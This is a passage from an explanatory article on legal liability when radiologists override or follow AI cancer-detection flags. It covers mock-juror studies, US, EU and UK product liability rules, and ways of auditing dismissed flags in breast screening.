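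The researchers randomised each group to one of five versions of the story. In one, the radiologist had no AI. In the others, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or correctly flagged it, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met her duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

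| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; false omission rate of 1% disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; false discovery rate of 50% disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Compared with no AI, a dismissed flag increased the share of participants who sided with the patient by 16.6 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. But nearly two-thirds sided with the cancer patient even without AI, so most of the radiologist's legal risk in that story came from missing a fatal cancer.

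When participants were told nothing about error rates, the AI's agreement with the radiologist helped her defence less than its disagreement hurt it. If the software had also missed the abnormality, they were only slightly less likely to side with the patient than when there was no AI, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Disclosing error rates clearly helped the radiologist in the brain bleed story, but the benefit was less clear in the cancer story. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8% for the bleed, but only from 78.7% to 73.1% for the cancer. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each cancer group had about 136 people, so the 5.6-point drop could easily be due to chance. AuntMinnie reports that the researchers suspect participants saw the two diseases and their outcomes as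 differing in severity.

Oddly, a false discovery rate of 50% helped the radiologist. At that rate, half of the flagged patients had the disease, which is an excellent reason to investigate. In Anna's case, a 2% chance of cancer was enough to justify recall. Participants probably assumed the AI was almost always right until they read otherwise. Bernstein says people often think of AI as magic, and the researchers suggest that any reminder of its imperfection may make jurors more forgiving.

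Screening flags are wrong far more often than those in the experiment. For flags on mammograms that routine reading had cleared, GEMINI's results imply a false discovery rate of about 99%. Nobody seems to have tested how jurors would respond to that figure. It is probably the defence's most useful statistic, provided that it comes from the same software, threshold and stage of reading as the disputed flag.

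Lawyers on both sides will be able to choose which statistics to present. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, says in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that simple information such as a false positive rate can greatly influence juries. But a juror could easily take a false positive rate of 5% to mean that 95% of flags are right, when about 90% of flags in a screening population may be wrong. An expert witness would have to explain the difference.

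### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

The same researchers tested whether it matters how the radiologist used the AI. In a study in *Nature Health* (March 2026), they gave 282 people a story about a 50-year-old in an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug. The bleed got worse and caused irreversible brain damage.

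*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint, compares how participants judged two versions of a case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it without the AI, then again with it, and reached the same conclusion both times. When she read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she read it twice. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33, calculated from these counts).

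AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the result for two readings is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment. Reading the images before seeing the AI's result may therefore remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with a correct flag. However, the two results come from different studies with separate participants.

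The experiment also can't show why the second version helped. In that version, the radiologist looked at the scan twice and formed an opinion before the AI could influence her, and participants may have credited her for either. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but that doesn't fit this experiment, in which the radiologist who read the scan once had rejected the AI's advice.

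PRAIM's delayed alerts automatically create something close to the two-reading version. When the AI's marks are on the screen from the start, a radiologist who wants the same evidence has to record her own reading first. This takes time, and the veterinary experiment suggests that reading first also makes radiologists less likely to accept correct flags, so a workflow that looks better to jurors isn't necessarily better for patients.

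### How much mock jurors can tell us

These experiments are good evidence that a few words about AI can change how lay people judge the same mistake. Participants were randomised, so differences between the people who read each version are unlikely to explain the results. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often a real radiologist would lose a negligence case.

The participants read a short scenario online and answered alone. In the *Nature Health* study, they first read a definition of the duty of care, according to AJMC. But they heard no experts argue over whether the bleed was visible, no cross-examination and no explanation from the radiologist. A good defence expert might narrow the gap by explaining why the flag looked wrong, while a good expert for the patient might widen it.

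Deliberation could also change these results. If 12 jurors were drawn at random from people like those who read the cancer story, at least seven would start on the patient's side in about 79% of juries when there was no AI, and in about 97% when the radiologist had dismissed a correct flag. If the initial majority usually prevailed, a 13.5-point difference in individual jurors' verdicts would become an 18-point difference in jury verdicts, and nearly every patient with a dismissed flag would win. But jurors do change their minds, and discussion could equally draw attention to weaknesses in the patient's case.

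The experiments also leave out much of a real claim. The *NEJM AI* participants decided only whether the radiologist had met her duty of care, and a patient who proves a breach of that duty can still lose on causation. Neither study included a mammogram, a consensus panel or a written reason for the override. The results are weak evidence about England, where judges decide, or Germany, where court-appointed experts have the most influence. The German physicians in Tacconelli's study rated the doctor's decisions as more reasonable overall than American lay people did, but they too judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice.

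### The incentive to recall too many patients

A radiologist is more likely to face an expensive lawsuit for rejecting a correct flag than for accepting a wrong one. If a radiologist overrides the flags on 1,000 women like Anna, any of the 17 with cancer could later use the stored mark as evidence. If the radiologist recalls all 1,000 instead, few of the healthy women will have grounds to sue, because a recall after a flag is easy to defend and usually does too little harm to justify a claim. The exceptions are women seriously injured by an unnecessary procedure.

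Baird describes this incentive in Penn State's article. If a radiologist disagrees with AI and is wrong, the disagreement will be used against her, so she may order extra tests to protect herself legally. Patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of those tests, and everyone shares the cost.

The threshold calculation from Anna's case shows how fear of a lawsuit could change the decision. The radiologist should recall Anna if her chance of cancer is above H ÷ (H + B), where H is the harm of a needless work-up and B is the benefit of finding a cancer now. Suppose that the radiologist also counts a cost to herself, L, for each cancer she misses after a flag. Her threshold becomes:

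p > H ÷ (H + B + L)

With B at 50 times H, the original threshold was about 2%. If L is also 50 times H, the threshold falls to 1%, and she recalls Anna, whose chance of cancer is 1.7%. If L is 100 times H, the threshold falls to 0.66%, and she would recall Anna even after a colleague had looked at the images and found nothing, because Anna's chance of cancer would still be about 0.7%. Anna gains nothing from the lower threshold, since the harms and benefits to her are the same as before.

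Many radiologists worry about being sued. In a Society of Breast Imaging survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% of respondents named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Some hospitals also store AI findings permanently with the images, so a dismissed mark remains available to lawyers. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that payments in American radiology claims averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025. News coverage may add to the worry. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports researchers' warning that these doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

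In an older talk reported by Yee in *ARRS BIS*, the radiologist Michael Linver said that the real risk of being sued is much lower than most radiologists estimate. L should reflect the chance that a patient sues and wins. The mock-juror studies did not measure that chance because they began with a lawsuit already under way.

These studies also did not measure whether radiologists recall more patients to protect themselves. European screening suggests that many still feel able to disagree with AI. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected alerts, and the panel in ScreenTrustCAD recalled only 4.6% of the women whom the software alone had flagged. But these radiologists shared decisions with colleagues and did not face American juries. A radiologist in the United States who reads alone has more reason to recall a woman she believes is healthy. Comparing recall rates at a US hospital before and after it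 started storing AI marks would test for this defensive behavior better than another survey of mock jurors.

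## Dividing responsibility between clinician, hospital and software maker

A patient whose cancer went undetected can sue the hospital and the software maker as well as the radiologist. The radiologist is the easiest to blame because her name is on the report. But she usually didn't choose the software, set its threshold or decide how many mammograms she had to read that day.

The American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, suggests a way to divide responsibility in its October 2026 guidance on AI agents that perform clinical tasks. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, health care providers should consider each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The guidance isn't binding and courts apply their own rules, but the same factors work well for cancer flags.

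### What each party controls

- The maker designs the software, chooses the training data and usually sets a default threshold. It also writes the instructions and the advertising, and it is in the best position to know where the software fails.
- The hospital chooses the product and the patients it is used on. It also decides who sees the flags, how much time they have, and whether to keep the default threshold.
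- The clinician decides what to do about one patient's flag. She can look at the images again, check the history and ask a colleague, but she can't inspect the training data.

Some failures involve more than one party. For example, a software maker may release a faulty update, the hospital may install it without testing it, and a radiologist may notice the problem but not report it.

### Three invented failures

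Suppose the software correctly outlines an obvious mass, and the radiologist closes the alert without looking at it. She is mainly responsible, and her employer would usually have to pay any damages. The software worked, so the patient has little basis for a claim against its maker.

The hospital would share the blame if it had made proper checking impossible, for example by expecting the radiologist to read 100 mammograms an hour, which would leave 36 seconds for each. Radiologists in the PRAIM study took a median of 99 seconds to read examinations with an alert. The software maker could also share the blame if its display made a probable mass look the same as a harmless speck.

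**A correct flag lost among false alarms.** A hospital replaces its mammography machines, and the software's false alarm rate rises from 5% to 45%. In the earlier example of 1,000 screened women, this would raise the number of flags from about 55 to 452. If the software still detects the same cancers, only one flag in 81 is correct, instead of one in 10. Three weeks later, a radiologist who has dismissed 40 flags that morning dismisses one that correctly marks a cancer.

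The clinician still had a duty to look at the mark. But the hospital could have noticed within days that the software was flagging nearly half of all women, and could have switched it off. If the maker knew that the new machines caused this problem and didn't warn its customers, it is also at fault.

**A cancer the software missed.** The software gives a mammogram a low score, one radiologist reads it as normal, and the woman has cancer. This alone doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong, since software with 80% sensitivity misses one cancer in five even when it works as designed. Responsibility depends on the other facts:

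| What else was true | Who is probably most responsible |
|---|---|
| Experts can't see the cancer even in hindsight | Nobody |
| A careful reader would have seen it without any help | The radiologist |
| The instructions excluded women with biopsy clips, and the hospital used the software on one anyway | The hospital |
| The maker knew that the software often missed cancers in women with clips, and didn't disclose it | The maker |

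In the last two situations, the radiologist may also be at fault, because a low score doesn't excuse her from searching the image.

### Suing the maker in the United States

Product liability, a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product, is mostly state law in the US. A patient may not have to prove that the maker was careless, but she does have to prove a defect. American law recognises three kinds:

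- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a corrupted installation. This is probably rare for software.
- A design defect makes the product unreasonably dangerous even when the maker builds it as intended. Many states require the patient to show that a safer design was feasible. One missed cancer wouldn't prove this, because every detector misses some. She would need evidence that better training data, for instance, would have caught cancers like hers without an unacceptable rise in false alarms.
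- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or disclose a known risk, such as poor performance in women with biopsy clips.

It is less clear whether software counts as a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. But in 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, who thinks courts are increasingly holding AI companies responsible for what their systems do.

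The software maker's liability also depends on how the FDA reviewed the product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most imaging AI goes through a lighter review, so patients can usually still bring these claims.

Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, a maker of drugs or medical devices can generally meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The doctor is the intermediary, who understands the risk and weighs it for the patient. If the warning was inadequate, the patient usually has to show that a proper one would have changed the doctor's decision.

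The learned intermediary doctrine helps makers of cancer software defend against claims that they failed to warn, but it doesn't automatically defeat a claim that the design was defective. It also assumes that the warning reaches a doctor who can act on it. Suppose the maker warns a hospital's purchasing department about biopsy clips, and nobody tells the radiologists. The maker could argue that passing on the warning was the hospital's job. The patient could reply that no doctor weighed the risk for her. American courts don't seem to have settled this for diagnostic AI.

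### Suing the hospital in the United States

A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of its employees. Many American radiologists work for separate companies, but a hospital may still be liable if the patient reasonably believed that the radiologist was part of its staff.

The hospital can also be directly negligent. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court held that hospitals must take reasonable care to provide safe equipment, choose competent doctors, oversee care and adopt adequate policies. Not every state goes this far, but these duties apply readily to AI. A hospital could breach them by buying software without checking how well it works on the hospital's own patients, or by ignoring reports of malfunctions. Strict product liability is less likely to apply to a hospital, since courts usually see it as providing a service rather than selling the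 device.

Hospitals and physicians also have a federal duty if software works worse for some groups of patients. According to the American Medical Association's 2024 principles, a civil rights rule requires them to make "reasonable efforts" to identify discrimination by clinical algorithms and reduce the resulting harm. The AMA supported the ban on discrimination but strongly opposed creating new liability for physicians.

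### Who pays under the licence?

Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and holds the radiologist 50% responsible, the software maker 30% and the hospital 20%. In some states, the patient can collect the full sum from any one of them, who must then recover the others' shares from them. Elsewhere, each may owe only its own share. A software licence can also change who finally pays.

But the hospital may have agreed to indemnify the maker, which means reimbursing it for such claims. If the agreement is enforceable, the hospital pays the maker's $300,000 as well as its own $200,000. If it also employs the radiologist, it probably pays the whole million. The hospital is then paying for design errors it could not see or correct, and the maker has less financial reason to fix them.

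An AMA issue brief on liability for clinical AI targets these clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). A hospital has the most power to resist such a clause before it signs the contract. The hospital could ask the maker to cover claims that arise from the software's design, carry enough insurance to do so, give notice of updates, and keep each version available for later testing.

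An indemnity clause in the software licence doesn't normally stop a patient from suing the maker, because she hasn't signed the licence. But other terms in it can help the maker by showing which tasks it agreed to perform, as a case about heart screening illustrates.

### The Alabama heart-screening case

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and he wanted to know whether he had inherited it. The clinic tested him under a screening programme licensed from a company called HeartWise and sent the measurements to the company's staff, who entered them into its software.

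The software classed Sampson's heart ultrasound measurements as normal. One of the clinic's doctors testified that he didn't think anyone had interpreted the images themselves before Sampson died. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner in effect gave him a clean bill of health. He died less than three weeks later, and a private autopsy attributed his death to an inherited heart muscle disease.

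His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors who owned it. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. In the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), the judges upheld part of that ruling and reversed the rest:

| Claim | Result on appeal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Failed | The alleged errors were in medical care, which was the clinic's job |
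| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | There was enough evidence that Sampson had relied on its website |
| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to dismiss this claim |
| Fraud by the clinic | Failed | No evidence showed that its waiting-room materials had changed his decision |

HeartWise argued that it had no duty to diagnose or treat Sampson because, under the licence, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court agreed that interpreting his scans and deciding whether to refer him were the doctors' responsibility.

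But the court didn't hold that such a clause protects a software maker from every negligence claim. It accepted that a serious mistake in a HeartWise report could foreseeably injure a patient. It also said that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and having accurate protocols in the software. Sampson's widow had not alleged errors in either, and had no evidence of any. On appeal she seemed to argue that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but she had not made that claim in her complaint, and her experts had not supported it.

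Bettelheim writes that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That leaves out the other reasons the negligence claim failed, and the fraud claim that the court allowed to continue. One judge would have rejected the fraud claim too, partly because Sampson had written on a clinic form that he heard about the programme from his sister. The decision settled only which claims could go forward, not whether anyone was liable.

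Her cardiology expert blamed the clinic for using the programme on Sampson at all. He said HeartWise had built it for people in their fifties, and that it made no sense to screen a 29-year-old for conditions that almost never occur at his age. A hospital that runs cancer software on patients outside its intended group could face the same criticism, even if the software works as the maker promised.

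The case is a limited guide to cancer AI because the software compared measurements with set protocols, and the court did not discuss how to judge a system that learns from data. The ruling also binds only Alabama's courts. Still, it suggests that a patient suing a software maker should say precisely what the maker did wrong, such as including too few women with dense breasts in the training data. If the patient claims only that the software failed to diagnose her, the maker can answer that diagnosis was the doctor's job.

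It also shows that advertising can create a risk that the licence doesn't remove. HeartWise's brochure claimed that its assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for many conditions. A company that tells patients its software finds cancers that doctors miss may struggle to convince a jury that it sold only a modest aid for doctors.

### What American doctors, hospitals and device makers want

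In its issue brief, the AMA assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health care organisations. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argues that physicians shouldn't be expected to protect patients from harm caused by AI when much of its development and use is outside their control.

In November 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates went further and called for new state and federal laws. According to Bettelheim and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, it wants laws that would:

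- protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended
- protect physicians who choose not to use AI or decline to follow its recommendation
- place liability for defective products on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor
- hold hospitals, insurers and technology vendors responsible when they require the use of a particular product and it causes a harmful error
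- make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

The insurance requirement matters because winning a case against a small company is worth little if it can't pay. Disclosure would help hospitals choose software and would make it harder for makers to rely on vague warnings.

Protecting physicians who reject AI advice is harder. A rule that disagreeing with AI is not in itself negligent would reduce the pressure to recall healthy women while leaving careless doctors liable. But immunity for every rejected recommendation would also protect a radiologist who closed a correct alert unread. The patient would have no claim against the maker, because the software was right, and might have none against anyone unless the hospital was separately at fault. A legislature that adopts the AMA's proposal should therefore protect only reasoned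 disagreement.

The AMA represents doctors, so its proposals favour them, but its members do want clearer rules. In a survey reported by AMA (2026), 81% of physicians used AI professionally, most commonly to summarise research and document care. Physicians ranked clear liability frameworks highest among the regulatory actions that would build their trust, and 85% wanted a say in decisions about adopting AI. Giving them a say would bring their control closer to the responsibility they already have.

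Hospitals and device makers have so far focused on who should monitor AI. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do it, because many systems are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

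Each group's position would leave more of the work to someone else, but effective monitoring needs both the hospital and the software maker. A hospital can notice that a model's flag rate has tripled without inspecting the model's internal workings, which hospitals rightly say they can't do. The maker can't easily see what happened to the patients afterwards, because the hospital holds their records.

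### New product liability rules in the European Union

Directive 2024/2853 explicitly treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a scanner or runs in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Older software could come under the new rules if it is substantially updated after that date.

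Member states have until the same date to put the directive into national law. Patients will sue under that law, so hospitals and makers need to check each country's version. If a country misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

To hold the software maker liable, a patient must prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A missed cancer doesn't always mean the software was defective, because nobody is entitled to expect a detector to find every cancer.

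The software maker holds most of the evidence about its training data and testing. If the patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

**Presumed defect.** The court must presume that the software was defective if any of these is true:

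- the maker fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce
- the software broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

A court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. In the missed-cancer example, the patient might show that the software had failed in several similar women with biopsy clips. She wouldn't have to explain what went wrong inside the model.

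These rules help patients most when software misses a cancer because of a hidden weakness. If a radiologist was also careless, the maker remains fully liable to the patient, though it may be able to recover part of the cost from the radiologist or her employer. A licence saying that doctors make the final decision can't exclude that liability, but the maker could cite its instructions as evidence of how much safety people should expect from the product. The rules help patients least when a clinician overrides a correct flag, because nothing was wrong with the software.

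A hospital can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the software outside the original maker's control. Moving the threshold within a range the maker allows probably wouldn't count, but retraining the model on the hospital's own scans might.

The directive doesn't cover ordinary negligence by hospitals and clinicians, which national law still governs. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

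### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets further duties for high-risk systems, which include much medical diagnostic software. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override their output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. So a hospital doesn't meet its duty by naming a radiologist as overseer if she has no time to look at the flags.

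The EU AI Act's oversight requirements don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of EU amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed them until 2 August 2028. The delay also affects product liability, because a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement. For more than a year and a half after the new liability rules begin, patients will be able to rely on breaches of existing medical device law but not of the AI Act's requirements.

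The Act also requires hospitals to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for breast screening, because a cancer the AI flagged but the clinician dismissed may not be found until the next screening, two or three years later.

### The "liability sink" in the United Kingdom

In June 2026, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against negligence claims, warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for AI, meaning that the blame for a system's failures falls on the person who used it, even if that person could not have prevented them. The society has a financial interest here because it helps pay its members' claims.

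Its proposed remedy involves the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity". Software built into a mammography machine is probably covered as part of the machine, but it is doubtful whether a program that a hospital downloads or uses over the internet counts as goods. The EU directive doesn't close this gap, because the EU adopted it after Britain left. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, announced a review of product liability in 2025.

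In NHS hospitals, the trust would usually bear the cost of a claim, not the radiologist personally, because it is liable for its employees' negligence. A scheme run by NHS Resolution pays the claim. Radiologists can still face a disciplinary investigation and damage to their reputation, and they need their own indemnity cover for private work.

The gap in the Act still matters because the NHS could end up using public money to pay for defects in commercial software. After paying a patient, a trust can ask a court to make the software maker contribute, but only if the maker was also liable to the patient. If the software isn't a product under the Act, the trust would probably have to prove that the maker was negligent, or rely on whatever its contract allows.

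NHS Resolution's planned guidance could set out what evidence trusts should keep and which contract terms they should seek, but only a court ruling or new legislation could make software a product in law.

### Should the clinician keep final responsibility?

Clinicians often have information the software lacks, such as the earlier mammograms GEMINI's senior readers relied on. The clinician may also be the last person who can stop an error before it reaches the patient. A clinician with no responsibility for the result would have less reason to look carefully.

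Doctors' organisations also want clinicians to stay in charge. In June 2026, the AMA adopted policies to keep clinical AI under physicians' oversight, as TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports. Under a framework it later published with the Digital Medicine Society, physicians remain ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect patients' goals, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. A speaker on an AMA panel, quoted by Medical Economics, called physicians "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" but also wanted developers to disclose exactly what their tools can and can't do.

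The opposing argument is that physicians can have less of this control than they appear to. Shefali Patil and colleagues argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that people blame physicians for AI-assisted errors because physicians appear to control how they use the technology. Physicians must then judge correctly when to trust it and when to overrule it, often without the information they need. The mock-juror studies support the claim about blame, at least for cases where the physician dismissed a flag.

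Clinicians can also be an unreliable safeguard, as the British eye-tracking study showed for cancers the software did not mark. Telling radiologists that they are responsible wouldn't necessarily restore their attention. And if the maker could always blame the radiologist, it would have less reason to find out why its software missed those cancers.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating control as all or nothing. A radiologist who sees a mark on a mammogram can examine it, so it is fair to hold her responsible for doing so and making a reasonable decision. She has less control over a cancer that the software didn't mark, because nothing prompts her to look there, but she can still search the image. A family doctor who receives a risk score may have almost no control if the software calculated it from outdated blood results that she can't see. Bettelheim reports a similar example from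 the AMA, in which an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results and the physician can't check the inputs.

The clinician should answer for her reading of the scan and for her response to what she could see. The hospital should answer for the conditions in which she worked, and the software maker for defects that neither of them could reasonably have found. If a hospital requires radiologists to recall every woman above a certain score, the hospital has made the decision to recall them and should answer for the harm from needless recalls.

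## Checking whether a service handles its flags well

A department head can usually get the override rate, the share of flags that readers dismiss, from the software's log, but it doesn't measure how well readers judge the flags. Suppose two hospitals each dismiss 900 of 1,000 flags, an override rate of 90%. Readers at the first looked again each time and dismissed 900 harmless shadows. Readers at the second closed the alerts unread and sent 40 women with cancer home.

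Comparing services' dismissal rates doesn't help much. GEMINI's senior readers dismissed 96% of flags and PRAIM's radiologists 52%, but the thresholds for flagging differed, and PRAIM has not yet reported how many women whose flags were dismissed had cancer. Women rarely have further tests after a dismissal, so a missed cancer stays hidden until it causes symptoms or appears at the next screen.

### Following the women whose flags were dismissed

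The most direct measure is the number of cancers later diagnosed per 100 overrides. A service can calculate this by linking each override to its records of interval and next-round cancers. English breast screening services already collect much of this information. Under national guidance, *Breast screening* (2024), they should review every cancer diagnosed within 40 months of a screen as a possible interval cancer. A service that started logging overrides in October 2026 would wait until early 2030 for that month's full results. Kelly and colleagues found that local databases could be missing interval cancers, so they added known cases to bring each service up to its nationally reported rate.

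The count needs a comparison, because some of the women whose flags were dismissed would have developed cancer anyway. In England, about 3 in 1,000 screened women have an interval cancer, and screening finds cancer in about 9 in 1,000 at each visit. At those rates, about 11 of 900 women would have a diagnosis by the end of their next visit even if the flags did not predict cancer. A service that found 18 cancers among 900 women with dismissed flags would therefore have only about seven more than expected. The service should compare its rate with the rate among women of similar age whom the software did not flag.

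The service should also check whether the cancer was at the spot the software had marked, because matching only the breast is too weak a test. Among the next-round cancers that the software flagged in Kelly's data, it marked the correct breast in 85.7% but the precise lesion in only 53.1%.

Even a mark in the right place doesn't prove that the reader made a mistake. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, reviewed 120 Norwegian interval cancers that had retrospectively received the software's highest score. The software had marked the right place in at least one of the two X-ray views in 93 cases, and in both views in 26. Only 25 of the 120 were both correctly marked and visible enough on review to suggest that a reader might have caught them. If the software had flagged these cancers live, an auditor who counted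 all 120 as wrong overrides would have overstated the readers' errors nearly fivefold.

Koch's reviewers could see the later images, which showed them where to look. The English guidance limits this hindsight by having at least two reviewers independently read the old mammograms, without seeing the ones taken at diagnosis, and record anything abnormal. They then check whether it matches the site of the cancer. They class the original reading as unsatisfactory only if the cancer was obvious and all of them would have recalled the woman. About 7% of interval cancers met both criteria. Another 13% showed subtle changes that most readers would have missed, and 80% were not visible on the old mammograms.

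### Reviewing a random sample

A three-year wait is too long for women whose flags are being dismissed now. A service can get an earlier estimate by asking a second reader to review a random sample of recently dismissed flags. The reviewer should see the same marks and earlier mammograms as the original reader, but not the original reader's decision. Mixing in some accepted flags, including proven cancers, stops the reviewer from assuming that every flag was dismissed. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, the service should recall the woman straight away.

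Suppose a service has 1,000 flags in a year. Its readers accept 100 and override the other 900. Of the women whose flags were accepted, 20 turn out to have cancer. Reviewers then re-examine a random 100 of the overrides and recall the women they are worried about, and tests find 2 cancers.

The estimated number of missed cancers is 2 ÷ 100 × 900, or 18. The review has found two of them, so about 16 remain among the 800 women whose images nobody has re-examined. If the estimate is right, the software correctly flagged 38 women with cancer, and the readers dismissed 18 of those flags, or 47%.

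But two cancers are very few to base an estimate on. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 3 to 60. If the true number is 3, the readers dismissed 13% of the correct flags, which would be a good result. If it is 60, they dismissed 75%. A larger sample narrows the range, as the table shows for samples that also find cancer in 2% of overrides:

| Overrides reviewed | Cancers found | Estimated total | 95% confidence interval |
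|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2 | 18 | 3 to 60 |
| 200 | 4 | 18 | 7 to 42 |
| 400 | 8 | 18 | 11 to 30 |

With 400 reviews, the service would know that its readers had dismissed between 35% and 60% of correct flags, which is precise enough to act on. At three minutes each, those reviews would take 20 hours. If a sample of 100 contained no cancers, there could still be up to 30 missed cancers among the 900.

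These intervals account only for sampling error. The reviewers will also miss some cancers, and if they recognise 60%, the best estimate rises from 18 to 30. The service should therefore still follow all 900 women through its cancer records.

### Comparing readers and patient groups

An audit of overrides can't detect complacency about unmarked images, because they have no flag to override. The service also needs to know how well its readers find cancers that the software missed, but there may be few of these to count. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the newer of two versions of Transpara gave its top score to all but 48 of 737 cancers that Norwegian screening had found. If a service flagged only top scores and found cancer at the English rate, it would see about one unflagged screen-detected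 cancer per 1,700 women. A service screening 20,000 women a year would see about 12, spread across all its readers.

A service can get more evidence by having each reader use the software on a set of stored mammograms that includes cancers the software is known to have missed. But readers may behave differently on a set with a high proportion of cancers, so the results are more useful for comparing a reader with her earlier performance than for estimating how many cancers she misses in the clinic.

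The time spent on each flag is easy to log but hard to interpret, because a reader can correctly reject an obvious nipple shadow in two seconds or study a subtle cancer for two minutes and still dismiss it. Very short times are most useful for choosing which overrides to review, especially when the software's score was high.

Comparisons between readers can be unfair. Suppose that ten equally good readers each override 90 flags, and 2% of the women have cancer. Each reader would miss about two cancers on average, but there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one would miss four or more. A manager who singled out that reader would probably be punishing them for bad luck. Readers who handle harder cases will also miss more cancers.

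Differences between patient groups can come from the software as well as the readers. In the English data from Oberije and colleagues, the software flagged between 33.3% and 46.8% of interval cancers, depending on centre, age, breast density and ethnic group, and the share was highest in women with dense breasts. Even if readers dismissed the same share of correct flags in every group, the groups would still have different numbers of wrong overrides. Kelly and colleagues found that two months of data from two services were not enough for firm conclusions about fairness. A single hospital will usually have to combine several years of results or pool them with other hospitals.

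### What the service can change

If the audit finds that most missed cancers were at the site the AI marked and that reviewers would have recalled the women, the readers need help. If the marks were usually in the wrong place, telling readers to trust them more would do harm.

**Changing the threshold.** A stricter threshold gives readers fewer false alarms to review but can also miss a cancer, as it did in GEMINI's simulation. Setting a separate threshold for each type of mammography machine can be more efficient. In a Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, this cut flagged examinations by nearly a third, but the consensus conference would still have had at least twice as many cases to discuss as under the existing system without AI.

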